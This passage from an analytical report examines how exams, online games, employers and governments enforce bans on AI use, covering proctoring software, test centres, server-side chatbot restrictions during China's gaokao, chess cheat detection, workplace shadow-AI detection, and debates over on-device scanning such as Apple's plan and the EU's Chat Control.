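This is stricter than US constitutional law, under which a search can be reasonable even if a less intrusive one was available. It also treats consent differently from the GDPR, which lets a public university rely on its public task rather than consent. But an institution that doesn't legally need consent still has good reason to ask whether students have a choice. If they have none, the case for the other three steps should be stronger.

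Suppose a public university gives 300 students a closed-book exam at home and forbids AI. It plans to require a lockdown browser, a full room scan and a webcam recording for every student.

Students who can't travel need remote exams, but those who live near the campus need them much less. The lockdown browser works reasonably well against a chatbot on the laptop. The room scan and the recording are meant to catch phones, but the software didn't detect the one used at Twente. The best argument for the scan and the recording is that they may deter some students, though nobody has shown that recording deters more than a live proctor would.

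A less intrusive plan would keep the lockdown browser, replace the room scan with a desk scan in private, and have a live proctor watch small groups. Students in Balash and colleagues' survey were more comfortable with a live proctor than with a recording. Giving up recordings entirely could also hurt students, because an accused student may need the footage to show what happened. The university could keep a recording only if the proctor reports a problem during the exam, and delete the others the same day. It would then have no footage for investigating suspicions that arise during marking, and the need to investigate these was one of the Amsterdam court's reasons for accepting longer storage. This small loss of evidence seems acceptable because so little cheating is found through the recordings.

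Students' consent would be meaningful only if the university offered a seat on campus at no extra cost and told them about it when they chose the course. A student with Ogletree's health problems couldn't use that seat and would need another option, such as an oral exam by video. On present evidence, the lockdown browser passes the test if these conditions are met, but routine room scans and recordings of everyone fail it.

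Valorant's ranked matches clearly need monitoring, because one cheater spoils a match for nine other people. The stakes are lower than in a licensing exam, but the harm is immediate. There is also much better evidence that the monitoring works, since Vanguard, Valorant's anti-cheat system, did best in the tests by Collins and colleagues.

On the third step, a driver that starts with the computer is hard to justify on a PC that qualifies for Riot's 2026 option, but it remains defensible on an older PC, at least for ranked play. Riot could also turn on the less intrusive mode automatically for everyone who qualifies, instead of leaving players to find it.

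Players can refuse monitoring more easily than students, who may need to take a proctored exam to graduate. But League of Legends players had already spent years, and sometimes a lot of money, on the game when Riot added Vanguard in 2024. Anyone else who uses the same PC, such as a parent who does the family's taxes on it, may never have agreed to be monitored. Vanguard's intrusion is justified during play, but the case for running it at other times is weakening. It is technically more intrusive than an exam webcam, but there is much better evidence that it works.

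### Safeguards

A privacy notice should state in plain language what the monitor can read, what it sends, who can see the data and when the data will be deleted. Bocconi's fine shows that leaving out retention periods can cause legal problems. Balash and colleagues also recommend that universities explain why they chose a particular system and help students remove it after the exam. Removing it shortens the time in which a flaw in the software could do harm.

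Proctoring guidance reproduced by the Dutch site Privacy-Web advises institutions to involve their data protection officer early, rather than just inform the officer afterwards. It also recommends discussing the options with student representatives and reviewing the impact assessment when circumstances change, such as when pandemic restrictions end. A university that adopted proctoring only because its campus was closed now needs a new justification.

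The company that makes the monitor should let independent experts inspect it, as Alangari and Alharbi recommend for kernel anti-cheat. An auditor could compare the data that leaves a test computer with what the company says it sends, and repeat the check after major updates. Such checks would have given ESEA's players a better chance of learning about the bitcoin program early. The company should also reward outsiders who report flaws, limit which employees can issue an update, and ask Microsoft to block old versions of a driver once criminals can exploit them.

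## Choosing between device monitoring and other ways to enforce the ban

Even a carefully audited monitor intrudes on honest people and misses phones, so an institution should consider the alternatives before requiring one. It can bring people to a supervised place, rely on a game or AI company to enforce the ban on its servers, judge the finished work, or change the task so that the ban is unnecessary. The ratings in the table are rough judgements because nobody has tested all five methods on the same people.

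| Method | Sensitivity | Intrusion | Cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device monitoring | Fair for programs on the device, poor for phones | High, especially with a camera at home | Low per person, plus staff time to review flags | Good for distant candidates, worse for those with old or unusual computers |
| Supervised place | Good for laptops and phones, worse for smart glasses | Moderate, and outside the home | Rooms, invigilators and travel | Poor for people who live far away or can't leave home |
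| Server-side enforcement | Good for services that take part, none for AI models on the user's own computer | Low, though other users may lose a feature | Low for an exam board, but other companies must cooperate | Good |
| Judging the output | Good for chess over many games, poor for essays | Low | Low, apart from disputes | Good |
| Changing the task | Good for an oral exam in person; not needed if AI is allowed | Low | A lot of staff time | Varies; oral exams are hard for some disabled students |

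### Supervised places

ACCA, an accountancy body with more than 500,000 students worldwide, ended most of its remote exams because its safeguards couldn't keep up with cheating. The Accountant reports that the decision followed a review of remote supervision, and quotes ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, as saying that it had worked "intensively" to prevent misconduct. In The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*, a student describes a friend who photographed exam questions and gave them to a chatbot, but one anecdote doesn't show how common this was.

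ACCA still allows remote testing for candidates in places without an exam centre and for some people with medical reasons, according to Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026). The law firm also questions whether accountancy bodies can afford exam centres and invigilators in the long term.

LSAC, which runs the US law school admission test, made a similar change in August 2026. Krinsky gives two reasons besides security. A small percentage of candidates have problems that stop them finishing the test, and most of them are remote. Remote candidates are also about 40% of all candidates but account for most score holds, which delay a result while LSAC checks it.

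These two shares are enough to calculate a minimum difference in risk. If h is the remote candidates' share of all holds, then

**relative risk of a hold = (h ÷ 0.4) ÷ ((1 − h) ÷ 0.6)**

Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 candidates test remotely and that LSAC holds 100 scores. If half of the held scores were from remote candidates, 50 of the 4,000 remote candidates (1.25%) would have a hold, compared with 50 of the 6,000 others (0.83%), a ratio of 1.5. The remote share of holds is more than half, so a remote candidate was at least 1.5 times as likely to get a hold. If that share were three-quarters, the ratio would be 4.5. The minimum ratio of 1.5 also applies to the problems that stopped people from finishing.

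A hold is more like a flag than proof of cheating, and LSAC may release the score after checking it. Remote testing also produces more events that need checking, such as a lost connection or a voice in the next room. People who plan to cheat may choose the remote test because they think cheating is easier there, and if so, some will look for another method at the centre. The figures support LSAC's claim that remote testing caused more trouble, but they don't show how much cheating the move to test centres will prevent, and Krinsky herself writes that in-centre testing is "not a panacea".

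The move to in-person testing affects many people. ABA Journal reports that 39% of the 26,559 people who took the LSAT in August 2025 did so remotely, which is about 10,400. LSAC planned more than 32,000 seats for August 2026. Candidates can apply to test remotely if a centre can't provide an approved medical accommodation, or if they live more than 180 miles or three hours' travel from one, according to Krinsky, in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*. Someone who lives two and a half hours away doesn't qualify based on distance and faces a five-hour round trip. A human proctor watches remote candidates live.

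Other bodies have kept remote exams, mostly for access and convenience:

- **ICAEW**, which trains chartered accountants in England and Wales, still let students choose at Certificate Level, the first stage of its qualification, in July 2026. ICAEW's *Exam centre versus remote invigilation* (2026) mentions the comfort and convenience of a familiar place.
- **The Association of Taxation Technicians** also kept online exams, but it explicitly bans AI tools, requires webcams and can disqualify candidates who break the rules.
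- **The National League for Nursing**, a US organisation that sells tests to nursing schools, added a second camera. National League for Nursing's *Upcoming Changes to Virtual Testing Security and Pricing* (2025) explains that candidates use their phones to show the desk and the area behind the screen, for an extra $5 per test. They then switch the phone off, so the second camera doesn't watch them during the exam.

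Brand, however, told the Financial Times that very few high-stakes exams still allow remote supervision, according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*. One large licensing body, the council of US nursing regulators (NCSBN), is nonetheless developing a remote version of the exam that nurses must pass to practise. It wants to reach candidates who live far from a test centre and to depend less on buildings that a disaster or pandemic could close, according to AONL's *NCSBN developing online NCLEX exam*. But the council says that today's remote exams don't meet its security standard, and it has set no launch date. Its plan is therefore weak support for using existing proctoring software in a licensing exam.

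Another advantage of a test centre over the home is that it can supply the computer. Candidates then don't have administrator access to the machine, and the centre doesn't need to inspect their private files. Smart glasses are still a problem at a test centre, but staff can at least look at the candidate from more than one angle.

### Rules enforced on the server

The best defence against a wallhack is for the server not to send the hidden information, as VanKuipers described in League of Legends. This works no matter how much control the owner has over the PC.

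With this design, the server has to work out many times a second which opponents each player could see. It also has to send an opponent's position slightly before the opponent comes into view, because otherwise players with slow connections would see people appear from nowhere. A wallhack can still reveal opponents during that short interval. The design hardly affects aimbots, because the server has to send the position of any opponent in plain sight. An exam board also has to show candidates the questions, so a server-side restriction on AI use would have to come from the AI company.

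Chinese AI companies have restricted their own tools during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) reports that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours in June 2025. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still recognised ordinary photographs but refused to answer questions about a test paper. Alibaba's Quark app also kept general image recognition but turned off its question-answering service, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026). Some apps also restricted replies to text that mentioned the gaokao (Zhang, 2025).

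The companies imposed the restrictions again in 2026, when 12.9 million people registered for the gaokao, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* reports that the restrictions applied only during exam hours and did not affect everyday questions, but also covered schoolchildren's homework apps. It is unclear how far the government directed the restrictions. Less than two weeks before the exam, Baidu said it had received no notice to restrict its chatbot.

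In *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, the journalists 伍 and 霍 (2026) tested whether the companies kept their promise. From outside an exam site in Shenzhen, they sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock paper on the first morning of the exam. It refused, and Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek refused the same image once the exam had begun. Since the paper was only a mock, the apps were evidently not just comparing images with the real questions. That makes sense, because the companies shouldn't have the real paper in advance, but it also means the apps turned away people who were only practising. The journalists didn't report trying the same questions as typed text.

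The shutdown adds to existing controls. Exam sites already use signal jammers, and bringing in a phone or smart glasses counts as cheating even if the device is switched off. Some Chinese internet users therefore doubted that the restrictions were necessary. *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026) quotes Xie Yongjiang, an internet law scholar, who replied that AI could magnify even the smallest loophole in how an exam is organised. The shutdown is cheap and hardly intrusive, so it may be worthwhile even if it stops only a few people from cheating. But nobody seems to have shown how much cheating it prevented.

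The gaokao shutdown of chatbot features would be hard to copy for ordinary university exams. The gaokao takes place at the same hours across a whole country, and a few domestic companies run most of the popular chatbots there. A university course with 300 students can't expect AI companies around the world to turn off a feature for an afternoon. If they did so for every course, students could hardly ever use the feature.

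Server-side enforcement also fails if the AI model runs on the candidate's own computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real gap might be somewhat longer because developers may tune small models for particular benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models of any size, which people can download and run themselves, have been about four months behind the best models overall since January 2026. The largest open-weight models need far more powerful hardware than a gaming PC.

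Ordinary laptops run weaker models, but the difference is shrinking. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that by August 2025, small local models did at least as well as the much larger Qwen3-235B on 78.2% of chat questions, up from 28.0% in April 2024. Users can also make up for a small model by running it several times. In experiments for *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model given eight attempts matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter model given one, while using less memory and time. A candidate would still need some way to tell which attempt was right. But a good chatbot from 2025 is enough for many exams, so an exam board gains little protection from local models being several months behind.

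Device monitoring and server-side enforcement can each block some AI use that the other misses. A lockdown browser can stop a local model on the exam laptop, and a chatbot company can refuse to process a photo of an exam question sent from a phone. Neither would stop a candidate from running a local model on a second computer.

### Judging the output

Chess sites have an unusually good way of judging play. Chess programs, known as engines, are much stronger than any human, so a site can compare each of a player's moves with the engine's choice. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed a well-known method that estimates how often an honest player of a given strength would agree with the engine. It then measures how far the actual games depart from that estimate:

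**z = (observed matches − expected matches) ÷ standard deviation**

Suppose a player of a given strength is expected to match the engine's move in half of 200 positions. If the positions are independent, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7 matches. A player who matches the engine 130 times instead of 100 has a z-score of about 4.2. About one honest player in 100,000 would score that high by luck. The real method also accounts for how difficult each position is and how bad the player's other moves were.

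With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, a site that screened a million honest players would flag about ten of them. A bigger problem is that the test can miss cheaters, because a strong player may need the engine only at a few critical moments. If the player in the example consulted it in five of the 200 positions, the expected number of matches would rise by only two or three, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. The site would need many more games to detect the cheating, and the player may have won the prize by then.

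Sites therefore combine statistics with other evidence. In 2022 Chess.com, the largest chess site, concluded in a report that the grandmaster Hans Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. It relied partly on moments when he switched to another window during a game, which a web page can detect. Niemann had admitted to some online cheating when he was younger but disputed the extent. Although judging the output works better in chess than elsewhere, Chess.com adds device monitoring when prize money is at stake. It has required players to share their screens and appear on camera, sometimes with a second camera showing the room, and has introduced a monitoring program called Proctor.

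An essay is much harder to judge because there is no single best next sentence to compare the writer's with. Josh Freeman, a strategy manager at the Office for Students (OfS), England's university regulator, warns that AI detectors are unreliable for take-home essays because AI can write a good essay that they miss. His argument is sound, and it gets stronger as the models improve.

Comparing students' answers with one another sometimes works better. At Brown University, Serrano noticed that many of his students had used the same convoluted proof as ChatGPT. This was good evidence that the exam had failed, but weaker evidence for punishing any one student, who might have found the proof independently or learned it from a friend. Fortune reports that Serrano sent his analysis to the dean and the provost, and later to the Academic Code Committee, which called the incident "a wake-up call" in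 its reply.

### Changing the task

In an oral defence, students explain work they have already submitted and answer questions about it, so they have to understand it even if they used AI to write it. eWeek's *Colleges Turn to Oral and Handwritten Exams as AI Disrupts Assessments* describes such exams, held in person or by video, as a popular way to deal with the AI problem. Video exams are weaker because students can use the covert assistants sold for job interviews.

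Oral exams take a lot of staff time. A 20-minute conversation with each of 300 students takes 100 hours, or 200 with two examiners. Six invigilators could supervise the same students in a three-hour written exam in 18 hours, plus marking time. Questioning only a random 10% of students, along with any whose answers look doubtful, would take less time. Because some students are chosen at random, an invitation wouldn't amount to an accusation. Oral exams also disadvantage some nervous students and those with speech difficulties, and an examiner who can see and hear the student can't mark anonymously.

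The other approach is to allow AI. In an example from the London School of Innovation, an entrepreneurship student uses AI to draft a market analysis. The teacher then assesses whether the student checked the assumptions, recognised the risks and responded sensibly when a simulated competitor changed its prices. Such assessments usually require students to disclose how they used AI.

That requirement can bring back the original enforcement problem. A student who gets more credit for unaided work has a reason to hide some of the help, and the university can't easily check. The ban is unnecessary only if the mark doesn't depend on what the student discloses. Open use also raises a fairness problem because some students can pay for better AI. A university can reduce this problem by giving everyone the same tool.

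Some skills still need testing without AI. A nurse has to notice a dangerous dose before anyone thinks to ask a chatbot about it, and a student who can't judge an argument won't notice when AI gets one wrong. *AI, assessment and belonging* (2026), from the British think tank HEPI, favours better assessment design over detection software, but expects universities to use both AI-free and AI-supported tasks. HEPI's *What generative AI reveals about assessment reform in higher education* (2026) treats redesign as a matter of resources as well as teaching. Redesign often requires smaller groups and more marking as well as new questions, which adds to its cost.

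### The dispute of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 the Office for Students (OfS) and Advance HE, an organisation that supports university teaching, published research on AI in English higher education. According to McVitty's *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector* (2026), the research drew on conversations with over 300 people at 127 or more institutions, and 91 of those people were students or represented them. Her summary calls relying on AI detection "a dead-end strategy". The accompanying guidance assumes that secure assessment will usually be the most effective way to verify what students know. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to 'protect sector's reputation'* (2026) reported that the OfS was urging universities to consider in-person and closed-book exams.

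Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, objected that a return to in-person exams across a whole institution would be "the worst thing we could do". According to Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), she thinks such exams test students' skills poorly. Turner's *Kelly Coate rejects Ofqual return to in-person exams* (2026), whose headline names the wrong regulator, reports Freeman's reply that the OfS sets a framework and doesn't tell universities exactly what to do. Freeman also argued that take-home work favours students who can afford better AI.

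The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, points out that the OfS report used the word "traditional" only once and also recommended assessments that include responsible use of AI. The guidance mentions presentations and oral exams as well as written exams. Coate objected to exams as an institution-wide policy, which leaves room for them in particular courses.

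Universities disagree about which risk to accept. One that relies on coursework may award degrees to people who can't do the work, while one that relies on exams may reward memory and speed over research and careful revision. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) cites a survey in which 94% of students used generative AI in completing assessed work, so coursework marks now partly reflect AI help. Much of that use was probably permitted, though, so the 94% figure isn't an estimate of cheating. The OfS research was qualitative, so it can show what staff and students worry about but not how much misconduct exams prevent.

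The OfS has the better argument about unsupervised essays that are supposed to be free of AI, and Coate is right that exams everywhere would be a poor replacement for them. A degree could include a few secure assessments of essential skills and allow AI in the rest of the coursework. McVitty makes a more practical complaint, that universities mostly know what they should do but need help with how to do it, at a time when they have little money for it.

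### A procedure for choosing

An institution could choose in four steps:

1. **Ask whether the person must work without AI.** If not, allow it and assess something that AI can't supply, such as the ability to defend the result.
2. **Find out who controls the device.** On its own computers, the institution can block AI programs and websites directly and has less need to watch anyone.
3. **Consider the stakes.** The more a person gains by cheating, the less the institution should rely on a device that the person controls.
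4. **Add other companies' servers where possible, but don't depend on them.** An AI company may refuse exam questions, but local models won't.

For exams that must be free of AI, the second and third steps lead to these choices:

| Stakes | The institution controls the device | The candidate controls the device |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as a weekly quiz | Block AI tools | Accept some cheating and give the quiz little weight |
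| Medium, such as a course exam | Block AI tools and have an invigilator in the room | Use a lockdown browser and a live proctor, then question some candidates orally |
| High, such as a professional licence | Hold the exam in a test centre | Move the exam to a centre; for exceptions, lend a locked laptop and use a live proctor |

Any remaining monitoring should still pass the proportionality test. Lending a laptop costs more than installing software on the candidate's own, but only the few candidates with exceptions need to borrow one, and the monitoring can't access their private files.

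Online games need a different order of measures. Players own their PCs, and a game company can't bring millions of players into a hall. The company should first keep hidden information on the server, then use anti-cheat for cheating the server can't prevent, and save the most intrusive checks for ranked and prize matches. For a final with a large prize, the organiser can bring the players to one place and supply the computers.

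## Monitoring AI use on work and personal devices

Some bans on AI last much longer than an exam or a ranked match. An employer may forbid chatbots all day on a laptop that people also use for everything else, and employers have enforced such bans since at least 2023. A government could in principle restrict how people use AI on their own computers at home. Monitoring privately owned computers for AI use is still mostly hypothetical, so the closest precedent is the dispute over scanning private messages and photos.

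### How an employer enforces a ban

An employer that owns its employees' laptops can keep the administrator password and decide which programs run. A central system uses a managed software list to install approved programs on every laptop and block or remove others. Network blocks stop the laptops from connecting to listed AI services. Data loss prevention tools examine what employees paste, upload or email, and can stop a transfer if the text contains sensitive data such as customers' card numbers.

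Data loss prevention is the best fit for employers mainly worried about confidentiality. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that Samsung banned generative AI for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. "Shadow AI" means AI tools employees use without the organisation's approval.

Each control has gaps. Canale and Soulis point out that network controls miss laptops outside the company network and models that run on the laptop itself. An inventory of installed products misses an agent written in a few dozen lines of code, because it has no installer. If an employee uses an aggregator, a company that resells access to hundreds of AI models, the network shows a connection to the aggregator but not which model the employee chose.

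Looking for suspicious behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because agents typically keep a connection open to a remote service and run commands, as ordinary programming tools do. Canale and Soulis built "behavioural twins", the same programs as their test agents but connected to a service without AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin. The researchers' program, Agent Detector, instead tries to identify the service at the other end of the connection. It flagged none of the twins and detected each of 12 test agents in at least three of five runs. It never reads content, and it shows the employee a notice instead of blocking anything.

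The test used a single workstation and artificial agents, so Agent Detector might do worse in a real company. It missed agents that ran only briefly and agents that connected through an unlisted relay. An agent that worked intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. If scans are independent, the chance of detecting such an agent at least once in n scans is

**1 − (2/3)ⁿ**

Agent Detector scans every hour, so the chance of it detecting an agent used throughout an eight-hour day is about 96%. It probably wouldn't detect someone who uses an agent for ten minutes. Unlike an exam board, though, an employer gets another chance the next day.

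### How much forbidden use continues

Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use. Employees can break a policy without defying a ban, for example by pasting confidential text into an approved tool. They may also hide permitted use because they don't want to look lazy.

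In a survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, 28% of respondents said they would use AI even if their employer forbade it (Security Magazine, 2025). The respondents were US desk workers with degrees who had already used AI for work, so the share among all employees may be lower. Only 22% said their employer actively monitored their AI use. Much of the survey evidence may therefore describe rules that nobody seriously enforces, which would make it a poor guide to what strict monitoring could achieve.

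Companies that sell workplace software have published higher figures. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a PagerDuty survey in which 66% of office workers had used AI at work despite thinking it wasn't permitted. Fortune (2025) reports that MIT's Project NANDA found workers using personal chatbot accounts for work at more than 90% of companies. That widely quoted number is less informative than it sounds, because a company could presumably count towards it with only a few such workers.

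Employees who have an approved AI tool have less reason to break the rule, but many still use personal ones. A Gartner survey of 12,004 employees and managers in early 2026 found that 88% of those with company AI also used personal AI tools for work, according to Dynamic Business. Some of their employers may have allowed this. Employers also can't easily tell work use from private use by the type of account. *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study* (Salivio, 2026) reports data from the security company Harmonic Security, which found that 45.6% of personal AI activity took place on plans that employers paid for.

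Less is known about workplaces where a leak could do the most harm. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, concludes that unapproved AI applications often stay in use for long periods, and that existing research offers little insight into how highly regulated sectors manage them.

### Bans on government devices

Governments have mostly banned particular AI services from official devices. In February 2025 Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government systems and devices and prevent anyone from reinstalling it. Texas and Taiwan had announced similar bans a few days earlier. These governments were mainly worried about security and where the data would go.

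An agency can easily check compliance with a ban on one named service on the devices it manages, but such a ban is narrow. DeepSeek publishes its models, so other companies can offer them, and blocking DeepSeek's website doesn't block those copies. That may not matter if the agency's aim is to keep data away from DeepSeek, but it matters a great deal if the agency distrusts the model's answers.

Employees may turn to other unapproved tools for practical reasons. Thomson Reuters says that government agencies often take a long time to approve software, while free AI tools are available immediately. An agency that removes DeepSeek from every official phone has followed the order, but its staff may still be using DeepSeek for work. The Australian order didn't cover privately owned devices. The European Parliament likewise turned off AI features on its own devices but only urged caution on private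 ones.

### What ownership fixes

An employer that owns its workers' laptops avoids much of the man-at-the-end problem. It can replace a laptop that fails a security check, and it knows what software each one should have, so remote attestation is more useful on them than on players' PCs.

Employees whose work devices are monitored can still use AI on their own phones or laptops. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found that three participants whose employers banned AI used it on a personal laptop. They had a strong reason to, because working without AI could make them slower and put their jobs at risk. Another participant, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to AI use that seemed responsible. Even good monitoring software achieves little if managers don't want to enforce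 the ban.

How much phones weaken a ban depends on its purpose. If the employer wants to protect data, controls on the laptop can stop someone from uploading an entire customer database, which would be tedious to photograph, but not from retyping a confidential paragraph into a phone. If the employer wants people to work without AI, they can use their phones to evade the ban almost completely. Some high-security workplaces keep phones out of the room, but most offices couldn't do this without causing a lot of resentment.

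A strict ban can make data protection worse. An employee who would have used an approved chatbot on a work laptop may instead use a free one at home, where the employer has no control over the data and no record of what leaked.

### Computers that people own

Few concrete proposals would put software on privately owned computers to detect AI use. Most proposals that affect home users restrict what they may possess or download:

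- **Josh Hawley**, a US senator, introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban imports of AI technology from China. Critics said it could make downloading DeepSeek's models a crime.
- **The UK government** proposed in 2025 to criminalise possession of AI tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, with up to five years in prison.
- **Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares**, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. An ordinary gaming PC falls far below that limit.

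Police could enforce the British rule as they enforce other bans on possession, by searching a suspect's computer. They wouldn't need to monitor everyone.

Models that run locally are the hardest case for any broader ban, because neither server-side enforcement nor network blocks can stop people from using a model they have already downloaded. An employer can still forbid the programs that run such models on its own laptops. On a private computer, monitoring software could compare file hashes with those of known models, but even a small modification to a model changes its hash. The software could also look for heavy use of the graphics card, but this would flag people who play games or edit video. It would also have to ignore the small models that computer makers now build into their operating systems.

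### Bostrom's universal monitoring

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the most extreme version of monitoring. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he asks what would happen if a new technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction, such as a nuclear weapon that people could make at home from common materials. Penalties wouldn't deter everyone, because a few people would use such a weapon even if they suffered greatly for it.

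Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" as a possible response. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI interprets the recordings in real time, and a human officer reviews anything suspicious and decides whether to intervene. The AI monitors people for any sufficiently dangerous activity. This scenario would support monitoring people's use of AI only if a model on a home computer gave individuals comparable destructive power.

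The scenario also shows how well the monitoring would have to work. If N people independently attempt an attack and the system stops each with probability s, the chance that at least one succeeds is

**1 − sᴺ**

If a system stops 99% of attempts to evade it, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. A game company can tolerate a few undetected cheaters, but a society threatened by home-made nuclear weapons couldn't tolerate even one undetected violator. No anti-cheat or proctoring system has been shown to stop anything like 99% of determined cheaters.

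Bostrom doesn't recommend building the panopticon. He gave the tag its Orwellian name as a reminder of how such a system might be used. He warns that it could help a despotic government stay in power, and that preparing one for emergencies is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on. He claims only that if certain inventions are possible, civilisation may not survive them without much stronger policing and global governance. That is a reason to study the tradeoff, but a weak argument for monitoring home computers now.

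### Scanning private photos and messages

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to look for known images of child sexual abuse on people's iPhones. Before uploading each photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, the phone would calculate a hash designed to stay the same if someone resized or lightly edited the picture, and compare it with a list of hashes from child-protection organisations. Apple would be able to read the results only after about 30 matches on one account. An employee would then check the images before reporting the user.

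Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Within two weeks, outsiders had extracted a version of the hash function from Apple's software and produced different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that this wasn't the final version and that its servers would run a second check. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

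In October 2021, 14 security researchers, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Ronald Rivest, published "Bugs in Our Pockets", a critique of on-device scanning in general. Their main objections were these:

1. **It searches everyone.** Police normally need a reason to search a person's belongings, but the scanner examines the files of people whom nobody suspects.
2. **The list can grow.** Software that looks for abuse images could look for political material after a change to the list, and users can't read the list to find out.
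3. **Offenders can study it.** The scanner is on their own phones, so they can test altered images until one passes.
4. **It can be attacked.** A flaw in the scanner could give criminals or foreign governments access to private data.

The second objection matters even more for AI, because a monitor that could detect chatbots would need only a new list to detect encrypted messengers or banned newspapers. The third objection is another case of the man-at-the-end problem. Cheat developers test their products against anti-cheat software in much the same way.

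Defenders of on-device scanning reply that without it, companies can't detect abuse in encrypted private messages. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in 2022 that such scanning could be made safe in many situations, for example by having several child-protection groups control the list of images to scan for. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, considers matching against known images effective and protective of privacy, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

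The defenders' case is strongest for known images, where the scanner only has to recognise a copy, and much weaker for new images and grooming, where software has to judge what a picture or conversation means. More than 500 scientists warned in September 2025 that detection across hundreds of millions of users would produce an unacceptable number of errors. They also objected to on-device detection of any kind because it undermines encryption. Their letter is quoted in *‘Danger to Democracy’* by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning. Recognising forbidden AI use is more like judging a conversation than matching a known image, because the same chatbot can help with homework or with a crime.

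In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law, which critics call Chat Control, that could have forced companies to scan even encrypted messages. eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* explains that Denmark abandoned the push for mandatory scanning in autumn 2025 and steered the member states towards a voluntary system. A separate temporary law that let companies scan messages voluntarily lapsed on 3 April 2026. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) describes how the member states revived it in July, after Parliament had voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The temporary law now runs until April 2028.

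Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from the permanent law too, but that is now in doubt. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that a leaked proposal from Ireland, which is leading the talks for the member states, would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan messages on people's devices before they are encrypted. The Parliament opposes making voluntary scanning permanent and wants compulsory searches aimed at suspects instead. The talks are due to end on 8 December 2026, but on 2 December the two sides still disagreed on important points.

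### Four conditions

Anti-cheat and proctoring are easier to justify than general monitoring because they more or less meet four conditions.

| Condition | Online game | Remote exam | Work laptop | Private computer under a general ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short session | Yes, if the monitor runs only during play | Yes | No | No |
| Refusable service | Yes | Only if there is a real alternative | Hardly, without changing jobs | No |
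| Narrow list of forbidden programs | Mostly | Yes, in a closed exam | Yes, if the employer writes one | No |
| Sanction the operator controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if the police enforce the ban |

A student who takes five three-hour exams a year is monitored for 15 hours. Someone who uses a private computer for four hours a day would be monitored for 1,460 hours a year, nearly 100 times as long. The software would also record far more material unrelated to the ban, such as medical searches and bank statements. Monitoring a work laptop fails this condition too, but the employee can at least keep private matters on another device.

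Users could avoid Apple's planned scan by turning off iCloud Photos, which made it less intrusive but also easy for offenders to escape. Enforcing a general ban on some uses of AI would involve the same tradeoff. A monitor that people could switch off would catch mainly the careless. To make it mandatory, the government would also have to stop people from installing another operating system or keeping an old computer, which would affect many who have no interest in the forbidden use.

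General AI monitoring is least likely to meet the condition of a narrow list. Abuse images are illegal to possess in most countries, and hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to store them. But a general-purpose AI model is legal and useful, so the government would have to ban particular uses instead of the program. The monitor would then need to read people's prompts, and the students Balash and colleagues surveyed were already uncomfortable with software that read their browser history.

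A game company can restore a wrongly banned account and a university can withdraw a false accusation, though often late. If a monitor reported people to the police, its operator couldn't stop the investigations that followed. Most reports could be wrong even at a low false-positive rate, because so few of the hundreds of millions of users would be offenders. In 2022 the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account.

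## Monitoring AI chips and data centres

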